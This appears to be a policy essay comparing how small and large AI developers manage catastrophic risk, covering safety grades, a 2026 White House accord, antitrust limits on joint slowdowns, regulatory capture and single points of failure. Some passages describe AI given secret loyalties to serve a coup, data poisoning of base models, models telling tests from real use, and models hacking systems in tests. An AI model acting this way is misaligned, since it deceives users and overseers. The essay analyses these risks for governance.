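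The table also suggests that the grades depend a good deal on disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. One of these is whether the company answered the survey, and another whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute itself organized. Companies that answered may also be more interested in safety, so the pattern does not prove that the grades are unfair. But a small company with good practices and nobody to write about them would do badly. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and that it could not assess how well companies protect their weights from theft.

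Small developers placed both near the top and at the bottom of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. The index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' use. IBM came first of 13 companies with 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, two much smaller companies that sell to businesses, came next, ahead of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lowest score, 14, went to both xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company with a small staff. The index measures disclosure in general, though, and a company can score well by describing its training data in detail without testing for catastrophic risks.

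METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. Most are large, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but one is Magic, a coding startup that reported having 23 people in August 2024. Magic's policy, which it published voluntarily, committed the company to a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities only after its models passed a certain score on a programming benchmark. That delay may be sensible for a company whose models are still weak.

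### What the largest laboratories have done

A published policy is weak evidence of care if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken, though governments have not yet replaced it with a durable one.

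Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its framework was the most detailed. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The condition makes Anthropic's care depend on its rivals', as in the race models. The argument for it is that a careful company that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead, which may be right.

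Large laboratories can also misjudge their own risks. In a review published in November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR's separate assessment that month, based on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. But the company had let an outside organization examine its data and publish an unfavorable conclusion. A developer that allows no outside review avoids such findings, so the companies with the most documented mistakes are not necessarily the most careless.

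OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and the public evidence does not show who is right. The three also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, a large safety staff would offer less protection than its size suggests.

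The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe similar weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over model releases, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after employees had been using it widely for some time. A large company can pay for experts, tests and written procedures, but its managers still decide whether to act on the results.

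### Separating size from everything else

Comparing similar companies shows the effect of size more clearly. Z.ai and Alibaba are both Chinese, publish open-weight models and have no safety framework. Z.ai's revenue is a tiny fraction of Alibaba's, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Reviewers attributed both scores largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' leadership in safety. If this is right, regulation led a small company and a very large one to take similar care, which is some evidence that legal duties can work for small developers too.

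The three failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so country alone does not explain the grades. Leadership seems to matter more. Anthropic and Mistral both began as startups in the 2020s and train general-purpose models, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking. Reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, while Anthropic's founders made safety part of the company's purpose from the start. Size may contribute to the gap, since Anthropic is now far larger than Mistral, but Anthropic was already publishing safety policies when it was much smaller.

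Open weights also affect the grades. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and this is nearly impossible to prevent once people can download the weights. A low grade on this indicator reflects a real danger, but the danger comes from publishing the weights, which companies of any size can do.

Companies behind the frontier also look less careful because a company whose model is clearly too weak to help make a biological weapon has less reason to run an expensive trial to check. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. This reason soon weakens, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. A company that postpones building a testing team may not have one when its models become dangerous. Good testing is also becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models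 more often distinguish tests from real use, so a company may learn less from a simple test than it thinks.

Published frameworks will become an even poorer measure of how much care small and large developers take. American state laws require them only from large frontier developers, and the institute notes that several companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. A large company may therefore have a framework because the law requires it, and a small one may lack a framework because it is exempt. To compare their care, an outsider would have to examine the precautions each takes voluntarily.

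Almost nobody has graded how truly small developers handle catastrophic risk, and none of the three comparisons includes such a grade. The institute chose its nine companies mainly for their position near the frontier, so they include no startup with a few dozen employees, no independent modifier and no ordinary product builder. Midjourney has a grade for transparency, and METR describes Magic's policy without grading it.

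Even if small developers are as careful on average as large ones, the least careful developer matters more than the average for harms that a single failure can cause. The grades of the nine companies already range from C+ to F, and hundreds of unrated companies probably vary at least as much. The exemptions also free frontier startups from disclosing most of what large developers must, so the public will know the least about these startups, even though their level of care is the most disputed.

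## Oversight, coordination and regulatory capture

A regulator with enough inspectors might catch a careless developer in time. Opponents of lowering compliance costs for small developers argue that five developers are easier to oversee than fifty. They assume that qualified inspectors are scarce, that even a small developer takes some work to supervise, and that a regulator hears little about exempt developers until something goes wrong.

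### How far inspectors stretch

Suppose a regulator has 50 inspectors who each work 200 days a year, for a total of 10,000 inspector-days. Before inspectors can judge a developer's tests, they must learn how the developer trains its models, who makes the decisions and how it protects its model weights. Assume this groundwork takes 80 inspector-days a year per developer.

| Developers | Days available for each | Days left after groundwork | Share of all staff time left for inspection |
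|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% |
| 20 | 500 | 420 | 84% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

With 125 developers, the groundwork would take up all of the inspectors' time.

A concentrated industry is harder to inspect than the table suggests. If five large companies do all the training and testing that twenty smaller ones would have done, inspectors have about as much to check. Merging twenty companies into five saves only the groundwork for fifteen, which is 1,200 days of work, or six inspectors. At $250,000 per inspector, the saving is $1.5 million a year. Recruiting six inspectors may be harder than paying them, since people who can evaluate a frontier model can usually earn more by building one. If developers had to pay for the groundwork, each would owe $100,000 a year. Most modifiers could not pay that, though it would be a minor expense for a frontier startup.

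A regulator can inspect some developers more closely than others. If it has 10,000 inspection days for 100 developers, and only 10 of them have models near the frontier, it can spend 10 days on each of the other 90 and still have 910 days for each of those 10. But to do this, it has to know which developers are near the frontier. SB 53 requires small frontier developers to report serious incidents, but a company below the compute threshold doesn't have to tell the state that it exists. An exemption therefore saves inspectors work but also removes information they need to decide which developers to inspect.

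Rare inspections deter little when fines are small. If inspectors visit a fifth of developers each year and find every violation, a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53, deters only violations that save a company less than $200,000.

Real agencies are not much larger than the one in the example. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and assistants. The UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff that year and a budget of about £66 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the predecessor of America's CAISI in 2024. The AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, whereas AISI and CAISI have mostly tested models under voluntary agreements. If AISI's technical staff did nothing but study the notable models that Epoch AI projects will be trained with more than 10^26 operations,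 there would be about three people for each model in 2027 and one for every two models in 2030.

When an agency relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, those companies have more bargaining power if the industry is concentrated. If three laboratories build all the frontier models, any one of them can block a third of the agency's view by refusing to cooperate. With ten laboratories, each refusal matters less, and inspectors have more companies to compare.

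### Agreements among a few

Another argument for having few developers is that they could agree to be careful, while fifty could not. Economists know the problem from cartels, in which companies agree to keep prices high and each is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose n equal developers agree to slow down and share the industry's profits equally. One that secretly speeds up takes all the profits until the others notice, after T years. The agreement then collapses and nobody earns anything. If future profits lose value at a rate of r a year, each developer does better by keeping the agreement when

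1/n ≥ 1 − e^(−rT)

Suppose developers value a dollar of profit next year at 80 cents today. If cheating takes two years to detect, the agreement can hold among at most two developers. The limit rises to nine if detection takes six months, and to 54 if it takes one month. Faster detection can therefore help the agreement hold more than having fewer developers does.

The formula is too optimistic for AI because a developer that pulls ahead may keep its lead after the others notice. It also treats all developers alike. Product builders could ignore an agreement on frontier training without undermining it, but a frontier startup could break it. Exempting such a startup from reporting makes T longer.

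### The White House accord

Six large companies reached an agreement within about a week in September 2026. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

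*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and hacking risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord also covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, which had happened in tests at several of the companies that signed.

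The speed of the agreement supports the claim that a few companies can coordinate, but its content is less impressive. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026) notes that the text is under 400 words and has no mechanism for holding a company liable. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already took or had promised some of the measures. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

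*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later accepted deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Illinois law is stricter because it requires a yearly outside audit from 2028.

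More than 30 people attended the meeting where the executives agreed to the accord, but only six companies signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Microsoft is developing its own models, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, ranked highest among American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison. The Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models and all the small developers are also outside the agreement. An accord among six companies can therefore make the leading developers somewhat more careful without affecting the models that anyone can download.

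The accord may still affect small developers. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord's final paragraph raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. If that happened, a startup could have to follow procedures that companies with thousands of employees had designed for themselves.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on behalf of other subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust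 laws* (2026), they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They say the coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors but not similar decisions that each makes independently, so the case may depend on whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement.

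For safety, the trouble is that slowing down alone accomplishes much less than a rule that binds every laboratory, as Gan's model showed.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work need not wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and is a vice chair of the White House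 task force on AI, doubted that the companies were sincere in seeking both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

A voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would give everyone else time to catch up, so "moat-digging" is an odd description of it. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if their rivals also had to slow down, or if the companies used their safety talks to fix prices or divide up customers. A narrow antitrust waiver could exclude those topics, but a broad one might not.

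An article in Lawfare suggests two less drastic options. Regulators could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts condemn some other agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. Congress could also copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) told the antitrust agencies that the government had withdrawn its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, so new guidance would fill a gap. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who addressed a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have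 more room to work together than the debate suggests.

Sharing test methods and warnings about incidents should be the easiest cooperation to defend, because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. An agreement on the pace of development is much harder to defend, although, judging by the race models, it would reduce risk the most. The ability to reach such an agreement is the greatest advantage a small group of companies has in coordinating, but they may be unable to use it legally without the government's help. If the government sets the pace by law, the companies need no private agreement, and the law can bind fifty developers as well as five, though enforcing it against fifty costs more.

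### What capture would look like

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulated companies shape rules or their enforcement in their own interest. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors.

Large companies have more money for lobbying, and companies in a concentrated industry can share the cost more easily. Suppose a favorable rule would be worth $600 million to an industry, and a campaign for it would cost $20 million. If the industry has five equal companies, each gains $120 million, so any of them would pay for the whole campaign. If it has a hundred, each gains $6 million and hopes that another company will pay. Having fewer companies therefore makes it easier for them to lobby as well as to agree on safety.

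A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule keeps out competitors. Suppose a rule costs a leading laboratory $5 million a year but has a 20 percent chance of keeping out a rival that would take $50 million of its annual profit. The laboratory's expected benefit is $10 million a year, twice the cost. A company's willingness to bear compliance costs is therefore weak evidence that it cares about safety.

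The 20 percent figure is doubtful. A few million dollars in compliance costs seldom decides whether anyone trains a frontier model, so heavy regulatory duties give the leaders little protection from one another or from well-funded startups. The motive to seek protection is more plausible against open-weight followers and modifiers, which have smaller budgets and whose cheap models take customers from the leaders.

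A company that wants to block rivals and one that fears its own technology may both ask for regulation, so the details of their proposals are more revealing. A company trying to block rivals would be expected to favor rules with high fixed compliance costs and low thresholds for coverage, and to oppose free testing for small developers. A company that fears its own technology should accept a regulator with the power to stop its models, and should have no objection to free testing for its rivals. A position that shifts whenever the company's interests shift is also suspicious. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that selfish lobbying changed a rule or its enforcement, and that officials would otherwise have chosen something better for the public.

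### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. Outside evaluators would check the laboratories' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation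 and incident reporting for frontier AI.

David Sacks, also a venture capital investor, criticized the draft's 10^25 threshold the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That is an exaggeration if he means most startups, since companies that build products on existing models train little or nothing. But the threshold is low enough to reach companies much smaller than the leaders. 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented for $2 an hour each and running at 40 percent of their top speed. The price will fall as chips improve.

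Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

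The two complaints partly conflict. If Bullock is right, an audit will cost a startup little, so it will do little to keep the startup out of the market. The other duties, particularly those on security, could still be expensive.

The low threshold, a tenth of the one in the state laws, is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. But the EU uses the same low threshold, and a company worried about safety could have chosen it because training keeps getting more efficient. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, even though it exempts smaller developers.

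The evidence is stronger that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government. The draft's demanding court procedure, limits on the Commerce Department and override of state laws would all make the company harder to regulate. Hashim attributes these provisions to Anthropic's experience as a target of the Trump administration. Fear of arbitrary enforcement is a legitimate reason to want courts involved, but the same protections would cover a reckless developer. Hashim considers some of the draft's other provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on security, models that escape and AI that automates AI research. These would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so they are some evidence of its sincerity.

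After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Because the draft never became law, it is evidence of attempted influence, not of capture. It does show how much access a large developer has, since a seven-person startup could hardly write a federal bill and get lawmakers to consider it. The public could criticize the draft only because somebody leaked it.

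### Lobbying for small companies

Startups also have powerful advocates. A venture capital firm that invests in many startups gains from regulatory relief for all of them, so it may pay for lobbying that no single startup would fund. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed it, so the dispute is not simply between large companies and small ones.

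Startup investors also have access to the White House. Sacks advised the president on AI while the states were writing their laws. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Andreessen Horowitz has also lobbied on antitrust policy. Its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) proposed rules for cooperation between companies that would not burden startups, which it said "fall well below relevant thresholds". It also urged the agencies to remain highly suspicious when competitors share plans for future output and innovation. The filing came five months before Amodei's essay, but that suspicion would make a joint slowdown harder to defend. It is a reasonable way to prevent cartels, and it also suits investors whose companies hope to overtake the leaders.

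Investors' requests for exemptions deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's draft. An investor who worries that fixed costs will put small companies out of business should welcome free testing and templates, and should accept a revenue threshold that exempts only the companies for which those costs are a serious burden. California raised its threshold to $500 million, which also relieved companies that could already afford lawyers.

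## Concentration and single points of failure

An exemption that investors want for their own benefit could still make the world safer if it kept society from depending on a few AI companies. People who worry about this dependence often warn of a *single point of failure*, a component, company or decision-maker whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it. In AI the phrase covers four dangers: a technical fault in a model that everyone uses, theft or sabotage at one company, a bad decision by one company that nobody can offset, and a seizure of power by the people who control the strongest systems. A new company may protect against one of these dangers without reducing the others.

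### A fault in a model everyone uses

Ordinary software already has single points of failure. Many websites run on the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it could put much of the web at risk. But because the sites share the language, one team can write the fix for all of them. If websites used ten languages, each flaw would expose fewer sites, but a separate team would have to find and fix the flaws in each language.

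Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that its competitor can also use. If both use the algorithm and it ranks a weak applicant too high, the second firm has no independent ranking that might correct the error. Under two conditions on how ranking errors behave, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever its competitor does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

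Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, who would be worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. In one standard model of ranking errors, suppose each firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 59 percent of the time. Both firms then switch to the algorithm, and the expected total value of their hires falls from about $124,150 to $123,310, a loss of less than 1 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. For catastrophic risk, the concern is a rare failure that affects everyone at once.

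*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how far failures coincide. It divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants, chance alone would make both refuse 1 percent, so an actual rate of 4 percent gives a ratio of 4. In the paper's tests, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio, while building them on the same general model had mixed effects. Training only a thin layer on top of the model made failures coincide more than retraining the model itself did. A company that modifies someone else's model can therefore add some variety, particularly if it has its own data.

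Different language models make the same mistakes often enough to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so the gap may overstate the shared error, but it shows that 20 separate decisions can give little protection against it.

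Variety also has a drawback when the alternatives are worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that a mix of algorithms provides better information than a single one if the single one is only as good as each of the others. Small developers' models are usually weaker than the leaders'. Suppose 100 hospitals all use a model that has a 1 percent chance each year of a disabling fault. If half of them switch to a weaker model with a 4 percent chance, the average number of hospitals affected each year rises from 1 to 2.5. But the chance that all 100 fail in the same year drops from 1 percent to 0.04 percent if the faults are independent. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might accept that trade, though someone trying to minimize average losses might not.

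### How much variety newcomers add

On November 23, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held 3,265,679 models, including 441,895 for generating text, according to *Spanner* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and found large family trees, in which developers fine-tune a base model and others then fine-tune the result. A fault in a base model can pass to all the models derived from it.

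*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from the site. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, went to a community that repackages other developers' models, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6 percent. Counting such repackagers as independent developers would greatly exaggerate the variety of models. But even when Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the developer of its base model, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose over several years from about 20 percent to more than half. Base models for open development have therefore become more varied, although these figures include image generators and leave out the closed models that many businesses rent.

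Models may make the same mistakes even when they don't share a base model. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from Writer, a much smaller company, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

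The effect of such correlation is easy to calculate. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Forecasters consulted | Worth, if people (r = 0.2) | Worth, if models (r = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

A thousand models with errors this similar would be less useful than two models with independent errors. Forecasting errors are only a rough guide to catastrophic faults, but the table shows why the number of developers is a poor measure of how well one can cover for another.

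Correlated errors can also weaken safety testing. When *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The bias was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family. If a public testing service used one laboratory's model to grade small developers' systems, the mistakes that model makes could go undetected across the industry.

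Developers may also share equipment. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, that Google Cloud was Anthropic's preferred one, and that Nvidia dominated the design of chips for frontier AI. A startup that rents Nvidia chips from the same cloud as its rivals would lose service in the same outage.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a few general models with thousands of specialized ones and a "router" that sends each question to the most suitable model. Most of the team works at Martian, an AI company. The paper cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that as a group of better-than-chance judges grows, it becomes almost certain to reach the right answer. But the theorem requires the judges to err independently, and the router would add a component that every question depends on.

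### Theft and sabotage at one company

Each new developer with valuable model weights gives thieves another target, but having more developers can limit the damage from sabotage. A saboteur who corrupts one company's model or training data reaches only the people who depend on that model, so reaching everyone in an industry with five independent models would take five successful attacks. If all five companies build on the same base model, one successful attack is enough. Vipra and Korinek warn that "data poisoning", or tampering with a model's training data, can affect every fine-tuned version of that model.

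*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a particularly serious kind of sabotage, in which someone gives an AI system a *secret loyalty* so that it appears to serve its users while working for one person or group. Foreign agents might do this, but Davidson and colleagues think a company's own executives are the greatest danger, because they can demand access that an outsider would have to steal. A secretly loyal system that helped build the next generation of models could pass its loyalty on to them.

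Proposed defenses against insiders tampering with a model include dividing its development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that anyone can check for later changes. Fingerprinting costs almost nothing, but separating teams is much harder for a startup with seven employees, who may all have access to everything. The founders of a small company also know all of its few insiders, which helps protect against a rogue employee but not a rogue founder.

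Concentration may encourage sabotage. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a project far ahead in hacking ability could secretly disrupt its rivals' training runs to extend its lead. Better security at the second- and third-ranked laboratories would help keep the industry competitive. SB 53's framework duty includes explaining how a company protects unreleased weights, so it helps protect competition, which is one of the goals of those who support exemptions.

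### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands makes society brittle. They call this approach *nonproliferation* and include in it licenses to build AI, bans on open-weight models and export controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on building capable models would be hard to enforce, because many organizations already know how to build them and the cost keeps falling. They say restrictions would still reduce competition, so more products would depend on the same models. They compare this with the spread of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a worm written for one system could attack computers everywhere. In their view, restrictions also draw attention away from other defenses, so there would be little other protection if someone leaked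 a model's weights or an adversary learned to train its own.

They prefer *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. For biological weapons, this could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether an attacker learned the method from AI or a textbook. For hacking, it could mean paying researchers who report software flaws and helping hospitals find flaws in their own software. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind closed ones.

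The argument is strong against relying on restriction alone, but much weaker as a reason to exempt small developers from safety duties. A duty to report incidents does not restrict who may have AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting among the policies that would help however AI develops. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. Exempting small developers from such duties would deprive defenders of early warnings.

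Most resilience measures do not require more AI developers. A laboratory that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether three companies or three hundred build language models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition, but they put it in a separate group of measures that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue these cautiously. They also grant that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together. Where defenses do not yet exist, a few months' delay gives people time to build them.

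### A bad decision that nobody can offset

A dominant provider can cut off its customers. Vipra and Korinek point out that it may want to if it competes with them, and that losing access could be catastrophic for businesses built on its model. They recommend reliability standards and *interoperability*, which lets customers switch models without rebuilding their products. A second provider is much more useful to a hospital if switching takes an hour than if it takes a year.

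If a customer's main model became unavailable, an open-weight model several months behind the frontier could keep most services running, and nobody can withdraw a copy the customer has already downloaded. This is one of the clearest benefits of having developers behind the frontier release open-weight models, whether those developers are large or small. The backup works only if the customer, or a hosting company it trusts, has enough hardware to run it.

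Large buyers can also diversify their suppliers by contracting with several existing companies. In mid-2025, according to Lawfare, the Pentagon's AI office signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. That gave the military four suppliers without adding a developer to the industry. Whether this protects the military if one supplier fails depends on how easily it can move work to the others and on whether their models share faults.

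If a laboratory releases a dangerous model's weights or loses control of a system, a more cautious competitor cannot undo the harm. At best, the competitor might have noticed the danger in advance. A rival with a similar model could find a flaw that the leading laboratory missed or ignored, and it would have a commercial reason to publish the flaw. A company that only rents the leader's model can report bad behavior, but it cannot inspect the weights or repeat the training.

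### Seizing power with AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and their refusal can stop an attempt to seize power. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. They identify three risk factors. Leaders could replace people with AI openly loyal to them alone, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities.

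The number of developers matters most for the risk that AI systems have secret loyalties. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to check its systems for them. The government and the military would also depend on that project for their AI, so one secret loyalty could reach every system they use. Several projects at a similar level could audit one another, and the military could have one company's AI monitor another's.

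Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to shrink because training costs are rising, a government might merge the leading laboratories, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. As evidence against this, they note that a data set of the models with the highest training costs includes only four groups up to 2020 but more than twenty after that.

A rival can act as a check only if it stays close to the leader, and a lead of even a few months may be decisive. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December 2026. At the average speed in Davidson's scenario, a company that far behind would trail by more than two years'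 worth of ordinary progress. His estimate is a judgment about something that has never happened, but if it is even roughly right, the trailing companies that compliance relief is most likely to bring in would offer little protection when it was most needed.

Adding leading companies also has a drawback, because power can concentrate inside each one as AI replaces the employees who might have objected or talked to the press. With five such companies, five chief executives would be in a position to attempt a coup, and the other four would have to notice an attempt in time to stop it. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger significantly greater with a single project, but still serious with several.

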